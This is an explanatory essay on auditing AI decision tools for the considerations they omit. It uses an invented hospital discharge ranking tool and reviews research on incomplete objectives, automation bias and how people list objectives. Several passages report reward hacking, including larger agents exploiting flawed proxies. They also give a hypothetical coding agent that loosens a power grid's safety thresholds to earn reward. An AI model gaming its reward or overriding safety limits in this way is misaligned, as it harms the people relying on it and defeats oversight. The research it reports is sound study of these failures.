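# Auditing AI decision-support tools for the considerations they omit

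## What it means for a decision tool to leave something out

A decision-support tool is software whose scores, rankings, summaries or recommendations a person or institution uses to make decisions. Courts, hospitals, schools and welfare offices use such tools. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) report in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that over 60% of people in the United States live in places where a risk score informs a judge's decision to release or hold a defendant before trial. They describe similar tools that flag pupils likely to drop out, patients who may be developing sepsis, and jobseekers who might benefit from a training programme. Decision-support tools range from simple statistical formulas to large language models that read text.

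A decision made with an AI tool should take into account certain considerations, such as costs, benefits, rights, legal duties and the interests of the people the decision affects. A tool omits a relevant consideration when it is absent from what the tool predicts, the rules that limit the tool, the information it uses and what it shows. Users get no warning of the omission, because nothing in the tool refers to the missing consideration.

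Every model has to leave out most of the world. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) gives the example of a transit planner's model that represents a bus by its capacity, route and fuel level. The model doesn't need to include the colour of the seats. Something left out counts as an omission only if the decision-maker should have considered it, and that judgement has to come from outside the tool.

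### An invented discharge tool

Suppose a hospital runs short of beds every morning. It buys a tool that uses each patient's electronic record to estimate the chance of an emergency readmission within 30 days of going home. The tool lists patients from lowest chance to highest. A bed manager starts at the top and asks the doctors whether these patients could leave early.

Patient A is 79 and recovering from pneumonia. He cannot get to the toilet alone at night, but he lives with his daughter, and the tool puts his risk of readmission at 6%. Patient B is the same age with the same illness. She lives alone and manages well, but two earlier admissions raise her risk to 11%. The tool therefore ranks A above B for early discharge. If A leaves early, his daughter will do about 60 hours of nursing that ward staff would otherwise have done. Discharging B early would not create extra work for anyone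 at home.

Suppose the hospital decides that one readmission is as bad as 200 hours of unpaid care. Sending A home early then has an expected burden of 0.06 × 200 + 60, or 72 hours. For B it is 0.11 × 200, or 22 hours, which reverses the tool's order. The tool's order is right only if a readmission is worse than 1,200 hours of a relative's time (the 60 hours divided by the five-percentage-point difference in risk). Someone might defend that weighting, but nobody at this hospital chose it.

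### Where a consideration can go missing

Five terms describe the parts of a tool, and the daughter's 60 hours can drop out at each of them.

| Term | Meaning | In the discharge tool | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | The quantity the tool predicts or maximises | Emergency return within 30 days | Any cost to the carer |
| Constraint | A rule that excludes some choices outright | No patient with a fever goes on the list | A rule against sending patients to a carer who has not agreed |
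| Input | Information the tool uses to compute its output | Age, diagnoses, earlier admissions, whether the patient lives with another adult | That adult's health, job and willingness |
| Display | What the user sees | Name, bed, percentage, rank | Any line about the home |
| Proxy | A measurable quantity that stands in for what people actually want | "No return in 30 days" stands in for "the discharge went well" | Everything that can go badly without a trip back to hospital |

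The input row is the one most likely to mislead. The tool records that A lives with another adult, his daughter, but uses this only to lower his estimated risk, without considering how his discharge would affect her. Earlier patients with someone at home came back less often, quite possibly because that person nursed them, so the carer's work is included only as a reason to send more patients home to carers.

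Other facts never become inputs because the form has no field for them. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a textbook chapter on fairness in machine learning, describes a system that assessed sick people for a state-provided caregiver. One field was for foot problems, and an assessor entered that one person had none because the person was an amputee.

Constraints protect a consideration in an all-or-nothing way. Laufer and colleagues point out that a constraint gives no reason to prefer one permitted option over another, and that the best solution tends to be at the limit. For example, a developer who must include some rent-stabilised flats builds the minimum number. If the hospital barred discharges that would take up more than 40 hours of a relative's week, a patient who needed 39 hours would rank the same as one who needed none.

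The proxy row needs a qualification, because readmission captures part of the carer's burden. Liu and colleagues name it as a common stand-in for quality of care, and it is a defensible one. *Needs and skills of informal caregivers to care for a dependent person*, a cross-sectional study, concludes that preparing carers before discharge could lighten their load and so prevent some readmissions. The target therefore includes a case where a daughter collapses from exhaustion and her father is readmitted on day 12, but it omits the harm to a daughter who copes by giving up her job.

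The discharge tool can reasonably be defended as only advisory where ward staff know about the patient's family and have time to use that knowledge. Readmission risk is worth knowing, and staff can add what the tool omits. The textbook chapter makes a similar case for human review, which leaves room for facts that no designer foresaw. For carers, though, the evidence is discouraging. *Engaging Carers in Co-Design*, a paper on building a readiness checklist for carers, describes written evidence of their involvement in discharge planning as limited, fragmented and often buried in progress notes. According to the research reviewed in *The indispensable intermediaries*, hospitals rarely consult family members about discharge. A bed manager with a ranked list probably does not know about the daughter. Adding one line about her to the display would fix this without changing the model.

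### Omissions that are harder to see

If a tool omits the burden on carers, the gap is easy to spot once somebody mentions carers. Some gaps lie in how the decision is framed, and even a careful reader of the tool's documentation may miss them.

A decision tool can leave out what happens after the period it measures. A discharge tool that counts only readmissions within 30 days records a success when a patient returns on day 31, or when his daughter injures her back in the fourth month of lifting him. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) calls this a misspecification of scope, in which the objective measures the right sort of thing over too little time or space. It gives the example of a city that monitors speeds only on its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets. The choice of time horizon can decide who benefits, though it often looks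 like a technical setting. For example, the UK score for allocating donated livers counts survival over five years only.

A decision tool can also leave out people whom the decision affects. Economists call costs that fall on outsiders externalities, and Laufer and colleagues apply the word to people who have no part in an optimised decision and may not know that anyone made it. Informal carers are a very large group to leave out, since they provide 60% of all care in the European Union, according to *Informal caregivers’ views on the quality of healthcare services*. A hospital could measure the burden on them with a questionnaire. For *Association Between Caregiver Strain and Emergency Health Care Resource Utilization*, researchers gave a standard strain questionnaire to the carers of 124 people who had survived critical illness, and 34 of the carers scored seven or more, the study's threshold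 for its high-strain group.

A tool can also leave out people who would benefit from a decision. When A is discharged, someone in the emergency department gets the bed, and the discharge tool represents that person no better than it does the daughter. An auditor who looks only for hidden harms will miss these benefits and may recommend a change that makes things worse.

Finally, a tool can leave out options. The discharge tool compares patients as if each one must either go home today or stay. It never proposes sending A home with a night nurse, or keeping him two more days while a physiotherapist teaches his daughter to lift him. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, argue that prediction narrows the options, since some interventions fit a risk score better than others do. In criminal justice, a risk score suits locking up the people with high scores better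 than it suits rehabilitation, so institutions that buy prediction tend to neglect other ways of getting defendants to turn up in court. The missing option may also be to add resources, such as another ward, which a ranking of patients cannot recommend. Liu and colleagues cite theoretical work and a case study of unemployment prediction in Germany, which found that where resources are very short, adding to them typically does more good than targeting them better.

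A decision tool can leave out a consideration without anyone acting in bad faith. Laufer and colleagues imagine a shirt company that minimises the price of its textiles and so chooses a factory with dangerous working conditions. The company may not have known about the conditions, or it may have known and kept them out of the model. The mathematics looks the same either way. An audit of the tool can show that the consideration is missing, but auditors need emails, minutes and interviews to find out why.

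### Misweighting, mismeasurement and "omission bias"

A tool can include a consideration but give it the wrong importance. Pan and colleagues define this error, misweighting, as the case where the tool's objective and the true one contain the same considerations but weight them differently. If the discharge tool counted the daughter's hours but valued them at a hundredth of a nurse's, it would misweight them. Mathematically, an omission is a weight of zero, but the distinction matters in practice because people can see a wrong weight in the code and dispute it, unlike a term that was never written.

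Some published classifications draw the line elsewhere. Pan and colleagues have a further category, "ontological" misspecification, for objectives that use a different quantity to capture the same concept, such as average speed in place of commuting time. They include in it a simulated pandemic policy whose objective ignores political cost. This is an omission in the plain sense, because nothing in the objective stands in for politics.

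In mismeasurement, by contrast, the tool includes the right consideration but measures it badly. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) takes an example from a Human Rights Watch investigation of Universal Credit, the British benefits system. The software took income into account, but it added up a claimant's wages over a rolling one-month window. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and lose benefit as a result. The equivalent fault in the discharge tool would be to treat "lives with another adult" as a measure of available care, which would count a husband with dementia as a carer.

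Mismeasurement can be hard to distinguish from omission when a proxy covers only part of an idea. The same paper discusses models that rate teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores. These models might measure good teaching badly, or they might leave out whatever a good teacher does that doesn't affect test scores. An auditor can decide by asking whether better data on the same quantity would fix the problem. Correct pay dates would have fixed the Universal Credit error, but even perfectly accurate test scores would not show that a teacher had noticed a child being bullied, so that part of the fault is an omission.

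Psychologists use "omission bias" for the tendency to judge harmful inaction more leniently than equally harmful action, which is a separate problem from leaving out a consideration. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models for this bias by posing each of 218 dilemmas twice, with the default reversed. In one version of a dilemma, a friend will put down an injured deer only if told to; in the other, the friend will do it unless told to stop. A model that answers "no" both times favours inaction regardless of what happens to the deer. The rate of double "no" answers ranged from about 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B. Omission bias affects how a decider chooses between acting and not acting after the considerations have been identified. A model could therefore list every relevant interest and still favour doing nothing, and the discharge tool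 omits carers even though it recommends action all morning.

### Why accuracy tests do not reveal an omission

Developers usually test a predictive tool on cases that they kept out of its training data. For the discharge tool, they would score past patients and compare the scores with which patients came back. A common summary is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who returned had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Liu and colleagues describe the standard benchmark this way, as the error of a score against a chosen target on a fixed dataset.

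Let *S* be a patient's score, *Y* whether the patient returned within 30 days, and *B* the hours of unpaid care at home. The AUC and every other measure of predictive error depend only on *S* and *Y*. If every carer's hours were multiplied by ten and the readmissions stayed the same, the tool's measured accuracy would not change. Testing on more patients or on another hospital's data would not reveal the omission. Comparing error rates between men and women, or between ethnic groups, would not reveal it either, because those comparisons also use only *S* and *Y*, sorted by group.

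A high test score can even be misleading. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of child-welfare hotline staff who screen calls to reduce both immediate danger and long-term neglect. A tool built for only one of these aims may do worse on the two together than its test results suggested. Omitted payoff bias occurs when a comparison makes a tool look better than human decision-makers because it leaves out outcomes that they also value. Call screeners who seem to make errors about immediate danger may be responding to signs of neglect.

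Audits can miss the same considerations as the tools they examine. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) warn in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* that an audit which begins after an institution has chosen the objective may certify an unjust policy. They describe a well-known US algorithm, which used patients' future health costs as a proxy for medical need, as "competently predicting the wrong thing". Accuracy tests are still necessary, since a discharge tool that cannot predict readmission is useless. A hospital could also survey carers and check the tool against *B*, but only if somebody had thought of *B* first.

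### The auditor's task

The auditor first lists the considerations that should bear on the decision, before the tool's own fields can influence the list, and then compares the list with the tool's target, constraints, inputs and display. The list may also be incomplete, so the auditor uses outcome data and cases where staff disagreed with the tool to test for considerations missing from both. Finally, the auditor estimates how much the search has still missed and reports the omissions that would change enough decisions, or serious enough ones, to matter.

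## When optimising an incomplete objective makes the missing cost worse

The harm from an omission depends partly on how hard a tool, or the institution that uses it, optimises for the target. An uncounted cost may stay about the same under light optimisation, but it tends to grow under heavy optimisation, because an easy way to do better on the target is to take time, money or attention from whatever the objective omits. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models this process mathematically and shows when it must lead to a bad outcome.

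### The model and its two theorems

The model represents each state of the world as L numbers, one for each attribute people value. More of any attribute is better if the others stay the same, and a utility function gives the overall value of each state. Every attribute also uses resources, so a budget rules out some states, and each attribute has a minimum value.

People cannot write down everything they value, so they give a machine a proxy that includes only J of the L attributes they care about. The machine changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing about which steps it takes to get there.

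Their Theorem 1 shows that if the process settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the machine could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy. The proxy would then rise, so the state could not have been final.

People might still be better off at that point, if the gains outweigh the losses. Theorem 2 gives two conditions that together guarantee harm. First, for any chosen level of utility, going far enough in any direction must lead to a state that either exceeds the budget or falls below that level. (Formally, the states within the budget that are at or above that level form a compact set.) Second, a missing attribute must have a minimum low enough that it can fall a long way. When both conditions hold, optimising any fixed proxy that omits even one attribute eventually pushes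 utility down to the chosen level or lower.

Diminishing returns are enough to satisfy the condition about extremes, given some technical assumptions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by the resources that increase uses. If sensitivity falls towards zero as an attribute grows, trades that were worthwhile at first eventually stop being worthwhile.

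### Why early gains mislead

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that ranks content for its users. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. Attention and screen space are finite, so the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard, so the designers include only revenue and engagement in the objective.

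Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero, and that the site starts with a healthy level of well-being and little revenue. The model allows many routes to the maximum, including the following one.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 18 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Back to the starting utility | 6.68 | 6.68 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 13.4 | 18 |
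| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

An auditor who compared the site at the first two stages would find that the proxy had risen by 4 and true utility by 2, and could correctly conclude that the proxy had tracked what people value up to that point. On this route, utility stays at or above its starting level until the proxy has made about 90% of its total gain, then falls by almost four points over the last 10%.

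Moving resources from well-being to revenue helps at first and later does harm because the sensitivities change. At the start, a unit of resources adds four times as much utility when it goes to revenue as when it goes to well-being. At (5, 5, 5, 5), it adds the same amount whichever of the four attributes it goes to. By the third stage, it adds nearly three times as much when it goes to well-being, yet the machine keeps moving resources to revenue. The proxy rises throughout and doesn't show the turning point, so an auditor would have to look at diversity and well-being directly. Choosing a different pair of attributes for the objective would not help, since maximising any two alone leads to a utility of 14.1.

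### How much the theorems prove

Theorem 2 guarantees severe harm only if a missing attribute can fall far enough. In the example, the floor at zero limits the damage, and Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* shows that a floor can prevent harm altogether. Neth's example has two attributes, happiness and beauty, and the proxy counts only happiness. Optimisation lowers utility from 6 to about 4.25 if it starts at (3, 3), but raises it from 4 to about 4.25 if it starts at (2, 2). Similarly, if the website had started at (1, 1, 1, 9.85), with a utility of 12.8, the incomplete objective would have made things better.

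Neth also objects that Theorem 2 excludes any case where there is a limit to how bad things can get, although proxies can fail in those cases too. Neth proposes another condition, Actual Balance, which requires that some attribute missing from the proxy is above its minimum today, and that every achievable state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. If this holds, fully optimising the proxy must leave people worse off than when they started. The website meets the condition because, with well-being at zero, the best use of the other three attributes yields 17.3, compared with 18 at the start.

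Auditors can use Actual Balance more easily than compactness because they can put it to people as a question. For the discharge tool, the question is whether any number of freed beds would make up for completely exhausting carers' time and strength. If the answer is no, the hospital should not push the readmission target as far as it will go. The theorems describe only where the process ends, so the hospital can't learn from them how soon the harm would arrive.

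### What simulations found in 2022

Pan and colleagues tested the problem in four simulated settings: motorway traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They used reinforcement learning, in which a software agent learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. For each setting they defined a "true" reward and at least one flawed proxy, for nine proxies in all. They trained the agents on the proxies, then scored them on the true rewards.

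The pandemic simulation used data from Austin, Texas. Each day the agent could tighten, loosen or keep the social distancing rules. The true reward included public health, the economy and political cost, but the proxy left out political cost. Agents with larger neural networks brought in restrictions earlier than agents with smaller ones. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, so the policy did better on both measures in the proxy. But it imposed strict rules while the public could see few signs of infection, which the true reward penalised.

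One of the traffic proxies measured speed only near the point where a slip road joins the motorway, while the true reward covered commuting times and smooth driving. Pan and colleagues labelled 16 of the policies trained on this proxy as clearly acceptable or clearly problematic, and nine were problematic. A related proxy, which replaced commuting time with average speed, shows how such a failure can happen. Small networks let the cars they controlled merge. Larger networks stopped those cars on the slip road so that the more numerous cars on the motorway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed but left the passengers on the slip road stuck.

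Pan and colleagues varied the size of the networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. With five of the nine proxies, larger networks got a lower true reward. In four of those five, the reward fell suddenly at a certain size, which they call a phase transition. True reward fell with one of the four proxies that only gave the right considerations the wrong weights, and with four of the five that replaced or dropped a quantity or measured only part of the road. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, but they fit the view that omission is the more dangerous error.

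More capable agents did worse because they could search a wider range of strategies, which made them more likely to find one that scored well on the proxy and badly on everything else. The small networks' objective had the same gap, but they were too weak to exploit it. A clean record with one version of a tool therefore gives an auditor poor evidence about a stronger version with the same objective.

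Checking for correlation would not have caught most of these failures. In most of the cases Pan and colleagues examined, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated, even for trained agents that did badly on the true reward. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states formally that a correlation across ordinary cases does not show that maximising the proxy will maximise the real goal. Developers therefore need to validate a proxy under the same optimisation pressure they will put on it.

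Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies without using the true reward, by measuring how far an agent's actions differed from those of a smaller, trusted agent. Their best detector for the pandemic proxy gave a problematic policy a higher alarm score than an acceptable one 88% of the time. For the proxy that covered only part of the road, the same detector did so 57% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected by chance.

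### What later work has confirmed or changed

Researchers still use these simulations. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes versions of the traffic and pandemic settings, with political disruption in the true reward. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) trained agents on the pandemic proxy without political cost and found a similar failure, in which the agents kept strict lockdowns even when infections were low. They did not vary the size of the networks, so their work supports the finding that the omission does harm but does not retest the one about capability.

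In the insulin simulation, Pan and colleagues treated the patient's health risk as the proxy and the expected cost of treatment as the true reward, taking the point of view of a patient with little money. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, with financial cost as the proxy and health as the true goal. Somebody has to decide first which of the two considerations is missing, because the simulation can't show this.

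Recent work on the role of capability is mostly theoretical. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) argues that more capable models can exploit subtler gaps in a proxy, and that an incomplete criterion is enough to cause failure without deliberate deception. To address this, it suggests testing a system on measures not used in its training.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) note in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that most published examples of agents exploiting a flawed reward were harmless, and that designers could usually fix the reward afterwards. But they prove, under certain assumptions, that a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes will do catastrophic harm unless its designers supply an impractical amount of information about what they want. An agent with limited capabilities and the same kind of objective can still do some good, a result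 they call Goldilocks' Law. In their hypothetical example, a coding agent runs an electricity grid and earns reward for reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them.

### When an omission does little harm

An omission matters little if improving the target does not reduce what was omitted. In the Atari game, Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible, although the true reward was the game's score. Agents with larger networks flew better and survived longer, and they earned points for passing checkpoints, so the proxy reward and the score rose together. An omission can also be harmless where there is a trade-off, if what is lost is worth less than what is gained.

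Selecting less strictly also limits the harm. Suppose the hours of care that patients on a ward would need from relatives have a standard deviation of 20 and a correlation of 0.3 with the discharge tool's safety ranking. If both roughly follow a bell curve, sending home the safest half of patients adds about 5 hours to the average carer's burden, compared with choosing patients at random. Sending home only the safest tenth adds about 10 hours, and the safest hundredth about 16. If the correlation were zero, the ranking would add no hours on average, however strict the selection.

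The table shows the effects of other changes to the objective in the website example. Each row gives the final state after optimisation from (2, 4, 4, 8), which has a utility of 18.

| What the website maximises | Final state | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue and engagement only | (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 |
| All four, with diversity and well-being at a tenth of their proper weight | (7.04, 7.04, 0.70, 0.70) | 15.5 |
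| All four, with diversity and well-being at half their proper weight | (6.32, 6.32, 3.16, 3.16) | 19.0 |
| Revenue and engagement, with the other two frozen at 4 and 8 | (3.16, 3.16, 4, 8) | 18.3 |
| Revenue and engagement, with a minimum of 4 for each of the others | (5.83, 5.83, 4, 4) | 19.7 |
| Two attributes at a time, with a new pair in each of three rounds | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20.0 |

Including a consideration at a rough weight can recover most of the loss, but the tenth-weight row shows that inclusion alone doesn't guarantee this. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove that an objective can include every attribute and still lead to severe losses if it trades them off wrongly. Their example is a restaurant agent whose objective includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but which gives up all satisfaction to serve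 more meals. They prove that such objectives exist but don't show that they are likely.

A binding constraint protects a missing attribute without assigning it a weight. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the machine cannot change the missing attributes, and the proxy values the others correctly, every gain in the proxy is a real gain. However, freezing the missing attributes puts most of the possible improvement out of reach, as the frozen row shows. A minimum level does better here, but only because 4 happens to be a sensible minimum. With a minimum of 1, the website would end at a utility of 16.

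Regularly revising the objective gave the best result in the table. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that people can steadily improve outcomes by putting the most sensitive attributes into the proxy and updating that choice as the world changes, provided the machine wastes no resources and moves slowly enough for people to react. If people also hold the missing attributes fixed in each round, and always pair the most sensitive attribute with the least sensitive, the process reaches the best possible state. The last row follows this procedure, trading well-being for revenue, then revenue for engagement, then well-being for diversity. Whoever revises the objective must know about all four attributes, even though it never contains more than two at a time.

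Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested a method for revising a flawed proxy reward. It trains an agent on the proxy, collects preferences between the agent's behaviour and that of a reference policy, and uses them to correct the reward before the next round. In all four simulations, agents trained on the corrected rewards outperformed the reference policy. However, a computer generated the preferences from the true reward, which already included political cost. A real panel that had never thought of that cost could not have corrected the omission.

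### Does this apply to a tool that only ranks?

The theorems describe a machine that keeps changing the world until its objective can rise no further. The discharge tool only ranks the patients already on the ward, and it can make a carer's situation worse only through the choice of who goes home. The harm on a given morning is therefore limited by who is on the list. This is closer to the weak selection described above than to the website's slide towards zero.

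The hospital can do the optimising that the tool does not. Suppose that early discharges go well by the readmission measure, so managers raise the daily quota. Readmissions stay low, partly because relatives are coping, so the managers raise the quota again and cut the budget for home nursing, which seems unnecessary. They justify each step with the tool's own figures, and together the steps optimise an incomplete objective, as the model's machine does. People can do this without any software. Neth describes a university department that maximises its publication count and floods journals with variations of the same paper. An auditor of a ranking tool should therefore find out which quotas, budgets and staffing levels the institution adjusts in response to the tool's scores, and how often.

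*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives a formal basis for the view that a tool which only predicts has no objective to get wrong, because users add their values afterwards. Gans compares training a model to estimate probabilities accurately with building the costs of different errors into its training. Under certain conditions, the model trained for accuracy is at least as good for every decision it might be used for, because building in the costs can permanently destroy information. But this result assumes that users apply the best decision rule to the probabilities they receive. When using a detailed forecast takes too much mental effort, Gans finds that building in the costs can be better.

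Effort is only part of the difficulty with the discharge tool. The bed manager has no figure for the daughter's time, so she would be choosing by readmission risk alone even if the forecast were perfectly calibrated.

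## Listing what the decision should weigh before looking at the tool

An auditor who starts with the discharge tool's screen has the same problem as the bed manager. Every field is filled in, and people are bad at noticing gaps in something that looks finished. The auditor should therefore list what a discharge decision ought to take into account before opening the tool, its manual or its list of inputs. Making that list takes a careful method, because people are also bad at remembering everything they care about, even with a blank page and plenty of time.

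### Gaps in a display that looks complete

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), tested whether people notice when part of a problem is missing. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system could fail into categories. Theirs sorted the reasons a car might not start into seven main branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". One group of experienced mechanics saw the full tree, imagined 100 cases of a car that would not start, and estimated how many belonged to each branch. A second group saw a tree without three of the branches.

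In the experiments, people who saw the shorter tree moved only some of the missing cases to "all other problems", as if the tree covered more than it did. Anyone who noticed the gap would have moved all of them. To use invented figures, if the first group put 8 cases under "all other problems" and 40 under the three branches hidden from the second group, the second group should have put 48 under "all other problems".

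Later studies found the same effect and looked for its cause. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations: people fail to think of the missing causes, they are unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they trust the tree's designer to have included everything important. Failing to think of causes was a broad problem, and uncertainty about branches sometimes added to the error, but trust in the designer explained none of it. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject made smaller errors but still did not adjust fully for the missing branches.

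Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, studied a related problem, in which a computer usually points out what needs attention but sometimes doesn't. On a simulated flight task, people without a computer aid outperformed those with a very reliable but imperfect one. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes the participants as 80 student volunteers in two equal groups.

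Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives details of what appears to be the same experiment. Each student flew eight short simulated flights, steering with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. Across the flights, 100 events required the student to press a button. For half the students, an automated aid announced the events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could miss events but the gauges and map were always right.

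The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, or 41%, while students without it, who had the same gauges, missed 0.18, or 3%. Because both groups faced identical events, *Automation* attributes the misses to having the aid rather than to a general tendency towards complacency. Overconfidence in the aid does not explain the difference, since the students who used it guessed that it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Warning users that a tool may be incomplete is therefore weak protection.

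The aid was still useful. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. The experiment supports checking an aid against something independent rather than discarding it.

The comparison with auditing is loose, because the students had about ten seconds to respond to a gauge and an auditor has weeks to study a tool. But the students had gauges that showed what the aid had missed. The discharge tool's screen doesn't show what the tool omits, so the auditor needs a list from elsewhere to check the tool against.

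### How many of their own aims people forget

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, tested whether people can list what matters to them in an important decision. In each of three studies, business students wrote down all their objectives for a choice in their own lives. They then ticked every objective that mattered to them on a master list of about 30, and matched the ticked items to the ones they had written. Any ticked item without a match counted as missed.

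| Study | Decision | Students | Objectives ticked | Already written down | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choosing an MBA programme, looking back | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| 2 | The same, with executive MBA students | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| 3 | Choosing a summer internship, still undecided | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

The paper's abstract puts the share missed at nearly half, but the averages are slightly over half in all three studies.

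Some of the missed objectives were important to the people who missed them. In the first study, the students picked their ten most important objectives straight after the matching exercise, and on average they had missed four of the ten. Seventy-one percent of students had missed at least one of their top five.

Students might have ranked their own ideas highly out of pride, or ranked the ones they had missed highly because the exercise drew attention to them. In the second study, the students therefore waited about a week before ranking their ten objectives, so that they would be less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. The missed objectives had an average rank of 5.8, close to the 5.1 for the objectives students had listed themselves. More than a third of the students had not written down the objective that they later ranked first.

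The third study tested whether people had missed objectives only because they rushed. Students had a week to think about their internship, received a reminder halfway through, and could consult anyone they liked. They still missed more than half of their objectives. On a nine-point scale of importance, they gave the missed objectives an average of 6.8 and the remembered ones 7.4. An objective that few students had ticked, included for comparison, averaged 4.7.

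Some students may have ticked extra items to look thorough, although they answered anonymously and rated the missed items as important. Bond and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that forgetting objectives leads to worse decisions. The master list in the first study left out an average of 1.8 of each student's own objectives, and the researchers added three popular ones for the second study, including the school's ranking.

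The paper also describes a case at Seagate, a disc-drive manufacturer that had bought about a dozen software firms and needed common aims for them. Keeney interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, prompted them with categories, and sent each one a written list to correct. Together they produced 39 specific objectives, which the group agreed described what the company wanted. The average executive had named 14 of them, or 36%, and no more than nine executives had named the same objective.

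We can calculate how a smaller panel would have done from the paper's table of who named which objectives. On average, three executives chosen at random would have named about 28 of the 39 objectives between them, and six would have named about 35. Adding people helps a lot at first and much less later, at least when they are all senior managers of the same company.

A panel of similar people can also overlook the same considerations. All 12 executives had objectives for the software business, but only one had any for society, even though society was one of the interviewer's categories. A hospital that asked 12 managers about early discharge might get a long list with very little about people outside the hospital.

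### Which prompts bring back the missing items

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, investigated why people miss so many objectives and what helps. They asked students who had just seen what their own lists lacked to explain the gaps. About half of those who gave a usable answer said they had focused too narrowly, and about a third said they had not thought hard enough.

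The earlier data supported the first explanation. When the researchers sorted the master list from the first MBA study into four categories, students had recalled an average of 2.6 objectives in their best category and 0.6 in their worst. If forgetting had been spread evenly, the figures would have been 1.8 and 1.4. People tend to forget whole categories, which suggests that the names of those categories could help them recall more.

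The first of three new experiments tested this with 20 doctoral students choosing a dissertation topic. They listed 7.25 objectives on average, then added 4.5 more after seeing headings such as "personal objectives after graduating". They rated the added objectives almost as important as the first ones. But the headings might not have caused the additions, because the students had also had a second try at listing objectives.

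The second experiment gave students only one try at their lists. It divided 158 MBA students into three groups, who listed their reasons for choosing a programme on a blank page, under category headings, or below four printed examples. Students given headings listed more items on average than those given a blank page (12.7 against 9.2), but both groups missed an average of 7.9 objectives from the master list, so the headings added detail without making the lists more complete.

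Students who saw examples missed an average of 10.8 objectives. All four examples concerned reputation or teaching quality, which may have kept students' attention on those topics. Similarly, in memory tests, showing people part of a list can make the rest harder to recall. The size of the effect is uncertain because the paper does not report whether the four examples counted as missed. Students with a blank page thought of an average of 2.2 of those four, so the counting rule could account for much of the difference between the groups, but the examples at least did not help.

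The order of an audit matters because a tool's fields act as examples of what to consider. The discharge tool's fields nearly all concern the patient's illness, so an auditor who reads them first risks listing more clinical facts and overlooking the other things the decision should weigh.

The third experiment compared six ways of asking people to try again. After 295 MBA students had listed an average of 6.4 objectives for choosing an internship, each received one of the six requests. Five of the requests began by warning that people typically list less than half of their significant objectives, that the missing ones are just as important, and that most people can find more with a little effort.

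| Request | Objectives added on average | Students who added any |
|---|---|---|
| Review your list, with no warning | 0.55 | 20% |
| Warning, then add any more | 2.77 | 88% |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| Warning, then add any more under four headings | 3.56 | 81% |

Asking people to check their work did almost nothing, while telling them that their list was probably only half complete increased the number of additions fivefold. People given higher targets added more items. Giving them headings as well as the warning made no statistically reliable difference. The students rated their additions as highly as their original objectives, which suggests that they were not just filling lines because they expected a longer list. Even after the prompts that worked, people recognised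 many more objectives when they saw a master list.

### Drawing up the list for the discharge tool

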